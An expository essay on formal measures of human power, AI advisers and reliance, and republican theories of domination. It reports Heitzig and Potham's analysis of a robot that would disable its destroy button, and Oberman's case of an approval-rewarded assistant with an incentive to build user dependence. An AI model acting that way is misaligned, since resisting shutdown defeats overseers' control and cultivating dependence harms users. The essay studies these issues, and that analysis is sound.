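*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, by Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Heitzig, connects the two measures through a third, called goal revelation. This is the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events that follows, so it measures how much an observer could learn about her goal by watching what happens. If the woman is equally likely to want any of the four things and her panel works, the result always identifies her goal, so goal revelation is 2 bits.

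They prove that

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

The directed information from the person's actions to what happens can't be greater than her empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum of that information over every way she could act, including the way she does act.

Goal revelation can't exceed the directed information, because her goal affects events only through her actions. It can be smaller, for example if she sometimes turns up the heating out of boredom, which influences the room without revealing anything about her goal.

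The floor comes from imagining an observer who assumes that she wanted whatever she got. Suppose each button works 90 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing. The observer's guess is then right at least 90 per cent of the time, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether it is right. When it is wrong, there can be up to 1.58 bits of uncertainty about which of the other three things she wanted, which adds up to 0.16 bits on average. At most 0.63 bits remain in total, so events must reveal at least 2 − 0.63 = 1.37 bits about what she wanted. In this case they reveal 1.8 bits.

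This calculation uses an exponent of 1, which makes her individual power log₂ 3.6 ≈ 1.85 bits. That is more than the 1.8 bits of revelation, so individual power can't itself be the first term in the chain. But the floor rises with individual power and reaches 2 bits when every button is certain to work.

### Three panels

Suppose someone rewires the panel without changing the labels, so that each button produces the result meant for the next one. When the woman presses "water", the heating comes on. A third panel controls none of the four things but can set the lamps in her room to any of 1,024 patterns. The table gives the three measures, in bits, for a single use of each panel.

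| Panel | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, wired correctly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four buttons, scrambled | 2 | 2 | −∞ |
| 1,024 light patterns | 10 | 0 | −∞ |

Scrambling the buttons leaves her empowerment at 2 bits because they still produce four different results. Goal revelation also stays at 2 bits, because when the heating comes on, an observer who knows the wiring can work out that she wanted water. But she never gets what she wants, so every capability is 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Heitzig and Potham avoid infinite values by requiring that her present situation always fulfil at least one possible goal, which keeps individual power from falling below 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop that requirement.

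The light panel gives her the most empowerment but is useless for all four goals. If she used the lamps to signal what she wanted, goal revelation could rise to 2 bits, but she still wouldn't get any water.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a similar example in which a robot helping a person must either let her flip any of seven switches that affect nothing she cares about or let her enter any of the four rooms she might want to visit. Over three steps, the switches give her 9 bits of empowerment and the rooms about 3.7. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the switches and keep her out of all four rooms.

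They also prove that swapping which goal leads to which result never changes goal revelation, provided that every goal is equally likely. So no measure that is unaffected by such swaps can guarantee that people attain anything. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, had noticed a version of this problem while designing interfaces that learn from their users. Randomly reassigning the keys doesn't change the mutual information between a user's commands and the next state. Their solution also rewards the interface when a user's commands depend closely on her situation, because they assume that people give more erratic commands when an interface is confusing. That would not help someone who trusted the labels and consistently pressed the wrong button.

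The scrambled panel matters for domination because interference includes misrepresenting someone's options. Whoever rewired the panel removed none of the four results, and the woman could still produce any of them if she knew about the change. Her empowerment stays the same because its definition ignores what she believes about the buttons. Her individual power falls because it depends on what she would actually press, so it can detect deception that a measure of channel capacity would miss.

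### Agreement in simulations and evidence from logs

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 environments of 50 situations each to see how often the measures disagree in cases not designed to separate them. In every situation a person had eight possible actions, and each action led to one of five goals with randomly chosen probabilities. The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 situations. On average, empowerment was 0.59 bits, goal revelation 0.50 and the floor 0.27.

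Ruiz-Serra and colleagues checked whether pairs of measures ranked the same situation best within each environment. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed in 57.8 per cent of environments, and goal revelation and the floor in 41.8 per cent. They compare this to a coin flip, which understates the agreement, since two random choices from 50 situations would match only 2 per cent of the time. Agreement fell as the number of actions and goals grew. The simulations also left out both problems shown by the panels, because every result was a goal someone might have and nothing was scrambled.

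Individual power is hard to observe in practice because it depends on how people would fare with goals they may never pursue. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second floor on goal revelation, which they propose for monitoring how much power the users of an AI system retain. It requires only two statistics from records of past interactions: the proportion of cases in which people attained the goal they were pursuing, P, and the average number of goals, intended or not, that each interaction fulfilled, K. With *N* possible goals, K/N is how often a result would fulfil a goal chosen at random, and the floor is

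P log₂ (P ÷ K/N) + (1 − P) log₂ ((1 − P) ÷ (1 − K/N)).

For the panel that works 90 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing, P and K are both 0.9 and N is 4, so the floor is about 1.5 bits. For the scrambled panel, P is 0 and K is 1. The floor is still about 0.4 bits, even though she never gets what she wants, because consistent failure also gives information about her goal. Anyone monitoring a system should therefore check whether people succeed more often than chance (here, a quarter of the time) before drawing conclusions from the floor.

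The records also have to include what each person was trying to do. And if people have learned to ask only for what a system will give them, their success rate will be high even if they can obtain very little.

### An operator who never disconnects the panel

Suppose an operator can disconnect the woman's panel whenever he likes but never does. Because Heitzig and Potham calculate her capabilities under the policy he actually follows, she has 2 bits of individual power, the same as if there were no operator. If his moods made each button fail one time in ten, her power, calculated with an exponent of 2, would fall to about 1.7 bits, but loose wiring that failed equally often would have the same effect.

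The measure was inspired by Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges people's well-being by what they are able to do and be. In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) argues that Sen's idea of freedom contains two requirements. What a person gets must depend on her preference, whatever it is, and must not depend on anyone's favour. His example is an oil-rich ruler who, like List's, provides generously for his subjects but could stop at any time. Pettit concludes that the subjects have good prospects but lack capability.

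Individual power meets Pettit's first requirement, because it considers every goal on the list, not only the one a person has. In this respect it is better than the gatekeeper's channel capacity, which falls to 0 if the lodger stops wanting to leave the hall. A locked door still reduces her individual power then, as long as the rooms remain on her list of goals. But individual power doesn't meet the second requirement, so the ruler's subjects would score well.

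The operator's unused power can still affect the score if it changes what the woman does. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham assume that people expect the worst action the robot hasn't committed itself to avoiding. Suppose she could try to get any of the four things without the panel, with only a 60 per cent chance of success. If the operator hasn't promised to leave the panel connected, she avoids it under this assumption, and her power is log₂ (4 × 0.6²) ≈ 0.53 bits. A binding promise would raise it to 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham chose the assumption to give robots a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. If she simply trusted the operator, she would use the panel and score 2 bits without any promise, much as the slave of a universally trusted owner counts as free under Ingham and Lovett's test.

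Heitzig and Potham also suggest making a robot assume that it might break down or turn against people, so that it avoids making them too dependent on it. If we assume a 1 per cent chance that the operator disconnects everything, the woman's power falls from 2 bits to about 1.97. An advantage of this penalty is that it doesn't shrink when the operator becomes kinder, because the 1 per cent is a fixed assumption. But it is tiny, given that she depends on him completely. If we assumed he was certain to act against her, we would be measuring her guaranteed value instead.

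Without such an adjustment, dependence can give a robot a reason to resist control. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the pause button working if her chance of pausing it at each step is below about 1 in 11. But it disables the destroy button unless she is very unlikely to use it, because losing the robot would permanently reduce her power. A slave owner could give the same justification for locking in a slave who would be worse off without him.

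### Which goals belong on the list

The light panel scores badly only because light patterns are not on the list of goals. If we added all 1,024 patterns, the light panel would give the woman 10 bits of individual power, compared with 2 bits for the panel that can bring water and call a nurse. The score also depends on how finely we divide the goals. If water in each of 16 glasses counted as a separate goal, a panel that only let her choose a glass would give her 4 bits.

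Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list of goals can be badly chosen or manipulated, and offer an alternative in which every possible state of the world counts as a goal. This removes the need for a separate list, but it makes the light patterns count again, because each is a different state. Someone still has to decide how much detail the model of the world should include.

They also suggest that a robot could learn which goals people actually have and give those more weight. That would deal with the light patterns, but it would lose the advantage over channel capacity. If the woman gave up on going out, the robot would learn to give that goal little weight, and locking the front door would hardly change her score.

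We might include independence itself among the goals. Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, discusses three cases that Sen used in replying to Pettit. In the first, a disabled woman has no help and can't leave her house. In the second, kind volunteers always take her out when she wishes. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Sen holds that she is equally able to go out in the second and third cases, and that the capability approach need not distinguish them. On the republican view, she lacks freedom in the second case because she depends on the volunteers' goodwill. Qizilbash replies that the capability approach can make this distinction too, if self-respect is one of the things people should be able to achieve and depending on volunteers would undermine hers.

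In Heitzig and Potham's formula, that means adding a goal. Suppose there are four places the woman might want to go, and we add "not depending on anyone's goodwill" as a fifth goal. With volunteers she can attain four of the five goals, which gives her 2 bits, and with servants all five, which gives her about 2.32. With 1,000 places instead of four, the difference would shrink to about 0.001 bits. The formula counts all goals equally, so the more goals there are, the less it matters whether she depends on someone's goodwill for all the others.

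## An adviser who can only talk: what a person can secure without the adviser's goodwill

An adviser seems to have much less power over a woman than an operator who can disconnect her panel, because he can only talk and she is free to ignore him. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that this freedom can shrink without anyone taking it away. In his example, a driver starts asking an AI assistant for directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later she follows them turn by turn and could not find the way alone. She wants to get to the same places as before, but she has lost the habit of overruling the advice.

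### How reliance grows

Oberman's model is a Markov decision process. In each round, the person either does what the adviser's message tells her to do or does what she would have done anyway. The share of her behaviour that follows the advice is ε. If T(x) gives the probabilities of the next state when she acts on her own, and D(x, m) gives them when she follows message *m*, the probabilities of the next state are

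(1 − ε) T(x) + ε D(x, m).

The share itself changes from one round to the next:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(m) (1 − εₜ).

Here η(m) is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is the fraction of existing reliance that fades each round. A flattering message might have a high η. The factor (1 − εₜ) slows the growth as less of her behaviour remains independent. If every message has an η of 0.1 and nothing fades, reliance rises from 0 to 0.10, then to 0.19 and 0.271, and approaches 1. If 5 per cent fades each round, reliance levels off at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.05), or two thirds.

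The model simplifies a good deal. How much reliance grows depends on the kind of message, not on the quality of the advice, so bad directions build reliance as fast as good ones. The model also leaves out people who use advice as a clue, such as a driver who guesses from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route.

### The worst the adviser could say

Oberman defines a person's power as her guaranteed value, which is the best result she can secure whatever the adviser says. For each plan she could follow when she acts on her own, we find the messages that would leave her worst off. We then take the plan whose worst result is best:

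W(x, ε) = max_π min_σ V(x, ε, π, σ),

where π is her plan, σ is the adviser's policy for choosing messages, and V is the total value she can expect, with later rounds counting for less. The calculation holds reliance at its present level and assumes that her own plan ignores the messages.

Taking the minimum removes any need to estimate how likely the adviser is to turn against her. Her guarantee is the same with a devoted adviser as with a malicious one, provided both could send the same messages. Oberman cites Pettit and presents the minimum as a way to quantify non-domination, since it measures her power against the adviser's arbitrary will whether or not he exercises it. Like List's possible worlds, it includes possible outcomes however improbable they are.

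Oberman calculates W separately for every utility function, meaning every way of assigning values to what the person might do and where she might end up, so the definition doesn't need probabilities over her goals either. One situation gives her more power than another only if it guarantees at least as much under all of them. This avoids Heitzig and Potham's problem of deciding which goals to include, but it leaves many situations unranked. For example, it can't rank a rich person who cannot leave the house against a poor one who can travel, because each has something the other lacks. To get a single number, Oberman uses the utility function the person had before she began taking advice.

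### Why more reliance never raises the guarantee

Guaranteed value cannot rise as reliance grows, whichever utility function we choose. Oberman's proof requires an assumption he calls Echo. Under this assumption, for anything the person could do by herself, the adviser has some message, or random mixture of messages, that recommends it and leads to the same results. "Carry on as you were" would be one such message.

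Given Echo, an adviser with more influence can always imitate one with less. Suppose a woman used to follow advice in 30 per cent of rounds and now follows it in 50 per cent. Her adviser could send his most harmful message with probability 0.6 and otherwise recommend what she would have done anyway. The harmful message would then determine her behaviour in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent of rounds, as it did earlier. He can therefore do at least as much damage as before, and usually more if he sends the harmful message every time.

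Without Echo the result can fail. Suppose a driver in a strange city arrives on time half the time when she finds her own way. Her navigation device can send only correct directions, which get her there on time 90 per cent of the time. The more she follows them, the more often she can count on being on time. But if the device could also tell her to carry on as she was, its worst message would leave her at 50 per cent however much she relied on it. Oberman thinks Echo is realistic for language models, which can produce almost any text. Under Echo, the guarantee can never exceed what a person could achieve alone, however expert the adviser.

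A little reliance can greatly lower the total a person can guarantee herself if one bad step spoils everything after it. If a perfect round is worth 1 and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, she can get at most 10 in total. Oberman shows that reliance of ε lowers her guarantee by at most ε/(1 − 0.9)², which is 5 when ε is 0.05.

A person who reads the messages and adjusts her plan to them might be able to guarantee more than this definition allows. Oberman proves that even she cannot guarantee more than she could get alone, but he leaves open whether the amount she can guarantee falls steadily as her reliance grows.

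### Thirty per cent reliance

In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy alternative worth 0. Left alone, she always does the hard task. Suppose she follows advice in 30 per cent of rounds. If the adviser always recommends the easy alternative, she still does the hard task in the other 70 per cent, so her guarantee is 0.7 per round. If a benevolent adviser always recommends the hard task, she gets 1 per round.

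The guarantee, unlike a measure in bits, depends on how much she stands to lose. If the easy alternative were worth 0.9 to her, the same 30 per cent reliance would lower her guarantee only to 0.97.

To measure harm, Oberman uses a second quantity, an index of what she has lost since she started taking advice. It compares what she could have attained alone at the beginning with what she can now expect from the adviser she actually has. He splits it into three parts:

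loss = value already steered away + guarantee lost − credit for a helpful adviser.

The credit is the difference between what she can expect under the adviser's actual policy and what she could secure under the worst one. In the two-action example, nothing she does today affects her options tomorrow, so the first part is 0. The table gives the other quantities per round at 30 per cent reliance.

| The adviser recommends the hard task | What she gets | Her guarantee | Guarantee lost | Credit | Index |
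|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Never | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The index falls to 0 as the adviser becomes kinder, while the guarantee stays at 0.7. The guarantee therefore tracks subjection and the index tracks harm, a distinction that the case of the kindly slaveholder requires. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Pettit's standard to a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor and likewise concludes that it would still dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

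The value an adviser has already steered away matters when a choice is hard to reverse. Suppose a woman has a job worth 1 per round that she could never get back, and her adviser keeps urging her to resign. At 30 per cent reliance, the probability that she still has the job after five rounds is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. Once she has resigned, she has no guarantee left to lose, but the index still shows a loss of 1 per round. She would bear that same loss even if she never took his advice again.

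The index leaves out any decline in the driver's own abilities, because it always compares her with the person she was at the start. If her sense of direction gets worse from disuse, she is worse off even on days when she ignores the assistant. Oberman acknowledges this omission and leaves it for later work, along with the possibility that advice changes what people want.

### When it pays to build reliance

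An adviser can have a reason to make people rely on it more without any interest in harming anyone. Oberman considers an assistant whose reward is the user's approval. He assumes that people who rely on it more approve of it more, because they second-guess its answers less. In each round the assistant can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that makes the user more dependent.

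In his numerical case, the second kind of answer costs 0.1 of approval immediately. It raises a new user's reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round, and each round counts for 0.95 times as much as the one before. Suppose reliance starts from 0 in each session. In a session of 15 rounds, building reliance in the first round pays off in the remaining 14, and the total gain is

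0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097.

That gain is slightly less than the payoff given up to build reliance, so the best policy never builds it. With a sixteenth round, the gain rises to about 0.102 and building reliance becomes worthwhile.

If the relationship has no fixed end and reliance never fades, the adviser's best policy is to build reliance for the first 64 rounds, until it reaches about 47 per cent, and then stop. By then, too little independent behaviour remains for building more reliance to be worthwhile. In the two-action example, the person's guarantee would have fallen to about 0.53.

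The fifteen-round threshold depends on invented numbers, so it does not give a safe length for real conversations. If each dependence-building answer raised reliance by 0.1, giving such answers would benefit the assistant in a session of only three rounds. More generally, with the same reward, an assistant might have good reason to encourage dependence over months but none in short sessions.

### Looking for reliance in real use

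Measuring ε directly would require knowing what people do after getting advice and what they would have done without it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment that comes close. Its 572 participants included people who entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money. They may have ignored the advice, or it may have matched what they already intended. If it matched, the result doesn't show whether they would have followed different advice.

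Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found more influence in a randomised trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*.

Growth over time is even harder to observe. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports a survey of 114 adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment a year earlier. During the experiment, some of them had talked to an assistant for at least ten minutes a day about matters such as stress and personal struggles, and their self-rated dependence on AI did not measurably rise. In the survey, participants answered questions about problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. Suh and colleagues measured this only once, so they could not tell whether it had grown, but they found that it was more closely related to turning to AI to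 manage feelings than to how often people used it. The kind of exchange also matters in Oberman's model, but there the growth of reliance depends entirely on the adviser's messages and not on what the person came for.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers or her actions do not fit her values. They mainly rated each conversation's potential to have these effects, because transcripts rarely show what someone really values.

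One language model screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a lenient test on a four-level scale. Anthropic reports the rates of severe cases.

| What a severe case looks like | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
| The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
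| The user hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
| The user says she cannot function without the assistant | 1 in 2,500 |
| The user hands over many decisions and actions | 1 in 6,000 |

Less serious cases were much more common. In about one conversation in 113, the user handed over significant decisions to a moderate degree. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. These are shares of conversations, not people, so someone who consults an assistant often is counted many times.

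Some users came back dozens of times for the exact wording of romantic messages and advice on when to send them. Sharma and colleagues found that a few later regretted it and felt that the messages had not really come from them. But signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in only 0.018 per cent of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, since people may regret a message without going back to tell the assistant.

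Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This lends some support to Oberman's assumption that approval rises with reliance, although Sharma and colleagues assessed separate conversations and did not follow anyone's reliance over time. In another sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine whether it rose because people were using Claude differently or because different people were leaving feedback.

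A person can delegate a task without obeying the adviser. Anthropic (2026) describes a study in which Stanford University researchers analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In more than half, the person delegated something that affected other people or was hard to undo. Yet in nearly three quarters of all conversations the person set the direction, and people usually adapted what Claude produced. Oberman's model does not account for people adapting advice, so treating every delegated task as compliance would greatly exaggerate ε.

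### Testing the adviser instead of the person

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how far assistants support people's ability to shape their own future. It covers 25 language models, with 500 simulated queries for each of six behaviours. In one group of queries, a user asks the assistant to make an important life decision, promises to act on the answer and gives reasons, such as stress, for not deciding herself. Another language model scored each response by deducting points from ten. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

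| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Avoiding manipulation of the user's values | 42.1 |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6 |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2 |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5 |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0 |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2 |

When asked to make a life decision, the models typically gave responses that expressed hesitation but recommended something anyway. To check the marking, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the responses. The marking model's agreement with the average human judgement was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. People evidently disagree about what supporting someone's agency means. The test also covers only single replies, although reliance develops over many.

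A high score would show that an adviser behaves well, like the one in the first row of the table for Oberman's example, but not what people could secure if he stopped behaving well. Some of the behaviours should still protect the guarantee in the long run, because people are less likely to grow reliant on an assistant that teaches them and leaves decisions to them.

The scores also show that an adviser's conduct can change quickly. On maintaining social boundaries, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 per cent and the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7. Someone who relied on the earlier model's responses had no say in whether the later one would respond the same way. If anyone dominates her, it is presumably the developer, who decides how to train the assistant.

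### Trusting a doctor or a map

The main objection to guaranteed value is that it counts sensible trust as subjection. In the two-action example, a patient who follows her doctor's advice nine times in ten has a guarantee of 0.1, while a man who follows a swindler's tips three times in ten has a guarantee of 0.7. By this measure, the patient is much more at her doctor's mercy than the man is at the swindler's, although she is probably wise to listen and he is not.

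Following good advice can make a person better off while lowering her guarantee. Suppose the driver in the strange city follows a navigation app on 80 per cent of her journeys. She arrives on time in 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 82 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent on her own, so Oberman's index is −0.32, a gain. But if the app's worst directions would always make her late, her guarantee has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

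Sharma and colleagues avoid this result by counting only harm to a person's beliefs, judgements and actions. They do not regard someone as disempowered if she has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. They accept that a doctor has the potential to disempower a patient, because he controls her prescriptions and shapes her understanding of her own health. Whether he does disempower her depends on whether he acts in what she considers her best interest. This resembles Oberman's distinction between the guarantee and the index. Under their definition, a patient with a kind doctor counts as empowered even if only his kindness protects her.

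According to *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), research on AI-assisted decisions often counts reliance as overreliance when a person accepts wrong advice. That test would miss dependence on an adviser who happened always to be right. For emotional reliance on AI companions, the paper's criteria are instead whether use has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy. These criteria are closer to the republican concern because they bear on whether the person could stop.

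Guaranteed value holds reliance fixed, so it does not account for whether a person would stop relying on a bad adviser. A patient who would change doctors after the first bad prescription is much safer than her score of 0.1 suggests. If she would lose only one round in a hundred before leaving, she can secure 0.99 per round. But the first bad prescription might kill her, and people do not always notice bad advice. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, most users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs. For such people, the assumption of fixed reliance may be close to the truth.

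Once a driver has a printed map, nobody can change what it shows, so the only risk is the mistakes it already contains. But the company that runs a navigation app can change its directions tomorrow. The doctor can change her advice too, and Oberman's minimum covers everything she could say, including advice that would end her career. To give the patient a better score than a slave, the measure would have to leave out whatever the law and professional discipline reliably prevent.

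## A friend who keeps the key to the drinks cupboard: reliance that is not domination

A measure that leaves out acts the law reliably prevents would give a patient a better score than a slave, but it assumes that rules stop a power from being arbitrary. Some philosophers think instead that, to avoid being arbitrary, a power must serve the subject's interests, follow her instructions or leave her equal in status. Others think it must not allow her to be wronged.

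In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit uses an example that Simpson retells. Someone, whom we can call Clara, wants to drink less. She gives her friend Dan the key to her drinks cupboard and makes him promise not to return it until a day after she asks for it. If she asks tonight, he will refuse. He interferes with her by removing one of her options, but he does so on her terms, so Pettit concludes that he does not dominate her.

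Simpson also considers the case where Dan makes her wait because she annoyed him, or because he thinks waiting is good for her. Dan would still be doing what she asked, but not because she had asked, and by Pettit's standard he would dominate her. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes an earlier remark by Pettit that sets a lower standard. Pettit wrote in 2008 that an alcoholic may thank someone for locking up the drinks. But the alcoholic might be just as grateful to someone who had never asked his permission.

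On the pure negative view of freedom, Clara is unfree to drink tonight whatever Dan's reasons are, just as Ulysses is unfree to steer his ship.

### What a right to the key guarantees

The numbers here are invented, since neither Pettit nor Simpson puts any on the example. Clara has guests coming tomorrow and has asked for the key today. Drinking with them would be worth 6 to her. Drinking alone tonight would be worth −4 by her own sober judgement, although she will beg Dan for the key this evening.

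| What Dan does | Value to Clara |
|---|---|
| Refuses tonight, returns the key tomorrow | 6 |
| Gives in tonight, lets her have the key tomorrow too | 2 |
| Refuses tonight and tomorrow | 0 |
| Gives in tonight, refuses tomorrow | −4 |

If nothing but goodwill binds Dan, he could do any of these things, so Clara's guaranteed value is −4. An enforceable right to the key after a day rules out the last two rows and raises her guarantee to 2, which is what she would get if she kept the key herself and drank on both days. With that right, relying on Dan could bring her as much as 6 and cannot leave her worse off than keeping the key. If she could also stop him from giving in early, her guarantee would be 6.

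This suggests a test for legitimate reliance: a person's guarantee should be at least as high inside the relationship as outside it. Clara passes if she has a right to the key and otherwise fails. But the test is too lenient when the alternative is terrible. Suppose a sick woman will certainly die unless the only doctor on her island treats her. Her chance of survival without him is zero, so relying on him can't lower it and she passes, even though he could demand almost anything in return for treating her.

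The test may also be too strict for ordinary friendships, since few friends could take each other to court over a key. Pettit does not always require legal enforcement. He thinks social norms, or the prospect of being slighted or ostracised, can be enough to restrain powerful people, and that people may need no protection against trivial penalties. Dan might return the key because their other friends would despise him if he didn't. This restrains him only if he cares what they think, so it is less reliable than a spare key in a neighbour's drawer.

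No right is completely reliable. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the neighbour will open the cupboard if Dan refuses tomorrow. We can then keep all four rows in the table and add 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 to each of the last two. These become 5.7 and 1.7, so Clara's guarantee is 1.7. The same method works for a judge whom a higher court usually corrects, because it accounts for both her ability to break the law and the consequences of breaking it.

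An exit adds an option at a price. If nobody can enforce Clara's right, but a locksmith will open the cupboard at a day's notice for 3, she loses only 3 instead of 6 if Dan refuses tomorrow. Her guarantee rises from −4 to −1. A locksmith who came within minutes for a small fee would reduce Dan's power further, but would also defeat the purpose of giving Dan the key, because people who bind themselves deliberately want leaving to be somewhat hard.

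### Rules, and who writes them

Lovett (2012), in *What counts as arbitrary power?*, argues for a procedural account of arbitrariness and against a substantive one. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, power is arbitrary unless it is reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. The rules need not be fair. Lovett doesn't propose a measure of this kind, but his account suggests taking the worst case only over the policies the rules allow, as with Clara's right to the key.

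Lovett illustrates the idea with a society in which one group rules the others without constraint. The weaker groups cannot challenge its position, so they ask only that it write its privileges down and let independent judges enforce them. The ruling group agrees, because the rules will favour it anyway. Lovett thought this would reduce domination. He even accepted that Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South, might have stopped being domination if officials had strictly followed explicit rules. It would still have been oppressive, but he thought other concepts could explain why.

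That conclusion is hard to accept, and a small calculation shows where it goes wrong. Suppose a member of the ruling group may whip a member of another group, which gives the victim a payoff of −10. A new rule allows only the stocks, which give him −3. The victim's guarantee rises from −10 to −3, a real gain, because no individual can now decide to whip him. But if the ruling group can repeal the rule whenever it likes, the worst case across all the rules it could adopt is still −10.

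A measure of rules therefore needs two figures, one for the present rules and one for those that the people in power could introduce. The *Encyclopedia* similarly notes that a rule can stop an individual from acting on his judgement alone while leaving his group free to decide everything without consulting outsiders. Lovett's later view, that any public constraint on people's ability to frustrate others' choices can reduce domination, fits the figure for the present rules. On that view, the reform can count as an improvement without implying that segregation under strict rules would be free of domination.

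### Interests and instructions

Pettit originally held that power is arbitrary unless something forces its holder to track the interests that the people subject to it avow or would readily avow. We could measure arbitrariness by how far the holder could leave someone below her best possible result. Clara's best result is 6 and her worst is −4, so the shortfall is 10 if only goodwill binds Dan. It would be 0 if a court supervised him as a trustee and reliably made him do what was best for her.

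The difficulty is deciding what her interests are. If they are whatever she says they are, someone taught by propaganda to welcome her position has no grounds for complaint. If they are whatever is truly good for her, Dan would not be dominating her even if he kept the key for ever because she would be healthier without it. Lovett objected that accounts based on the common good turn a dispute about domination into one about what that good is. People who disagree with the official answer will still feel that someone is imposing his will on them.

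Pettit's later account defines domination in terms of control instead of interests. In Simpson's summary, someone who has power over a person does not dominate her if he can use it only on terms that she imposes. On this account, Dan dominates Clara if he keeps the key for the sake of her health after she has properly asked for it back.

We can measure control by counting how many of Clara's possible instructions the key holder would follow. Suppose she could have told Dan to return the key at once, after a day, after a week or after a month. A loyal friend would have followed all four instructions. A friend who makes her wait a day out of annoyance, or because he is sure he knows best, would have followed only the second. Clara did in fact say "after a day", so all of them behave the same way, and we can tell them apart only by changing the instruction.

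Clara's control is the share of her instructions that Dan would follow under his least cooperative attitude. It is 1/4 if the worst he might do is always make her wait a day, and 0 if he might do the opposite of what she says. It would be 1 if she could enforce any of the four instructions. Counting the instructions he follows works better here than mutual information. Mutual information would give a perfect score to a friend who consistently followed the wrong instruction, as it did for the panel with scrambled buttons.

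The formula doesn't determine which instruction counts. If Clara told Dan yesterday to ignore her pleas for the key, and tonight she pleads for it, he must disobey one instruction to follow the other. Pettit's example seems easy because the delay is short and she can end the arrangement. If she had told Dan to keep the key for life and ignore everything she said later, he could follow that instruction perfectly while she had no control. A rule that people can always revoke their instructions after reasonable notice would help, but someone would still have to decide how much notice is reasonable.

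Control is even harder to share. If Dan held the keys for 101 people and they voted on how long he should make everyone wait, Clara would seldom have the deciding vote. Republicans could reply that a fair share of control is enough. But the *Encyclopedia* points out that fairness is a moral notion. Pettit wanted to define domination without relying on moral notions.

### A mugger in the park

Rules, interests and instructions all concern what constrains a power. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, focuses more on where the power comes from. A mugger points a gun at someone walking through a park and demands her valuables. Pettit counts this as domination, but Gädeke thinks this creates a dilemma for his view. If the mugger dominates only the person he is pointing the gun at, domination is no different from interference. If the ability to shoot is enough, he also dominates everyone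 else within range, including a sunbather who has not noticed him.

Pettit adds that the mugger must have the gun ready and know whom he could shoot. This excludes a man who has left his gun at home and people the mugger hasn't seen. But Gädeke points out that this requirement doesn't resolve the dilemma, because the sunbather may be in full view.

Gädeke's solution is to count only power that laws, norms or shared practices create and maintain, which excludes a passing opportunity to interfere. The law makes a slave his owner's property, even if the slave is stronger and cleverer. Norms can also create such power without legal support. Gädeke describes a society that has outlawed rape but treats a woman's refusal as part of flirting and blames her if she complains. Men there have power over women whether or not they use it.

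The *Encyclopedia* gives a case in which a mugger has the opportunity to harm his victim, but the victim has all the social power. The mugger has just escaped from slavery, and the victim is an elderly slaveholder. For a few minutes the mugger can do what he likes to the slaveholder, but the whole society is ready to return the mugger to slavery.

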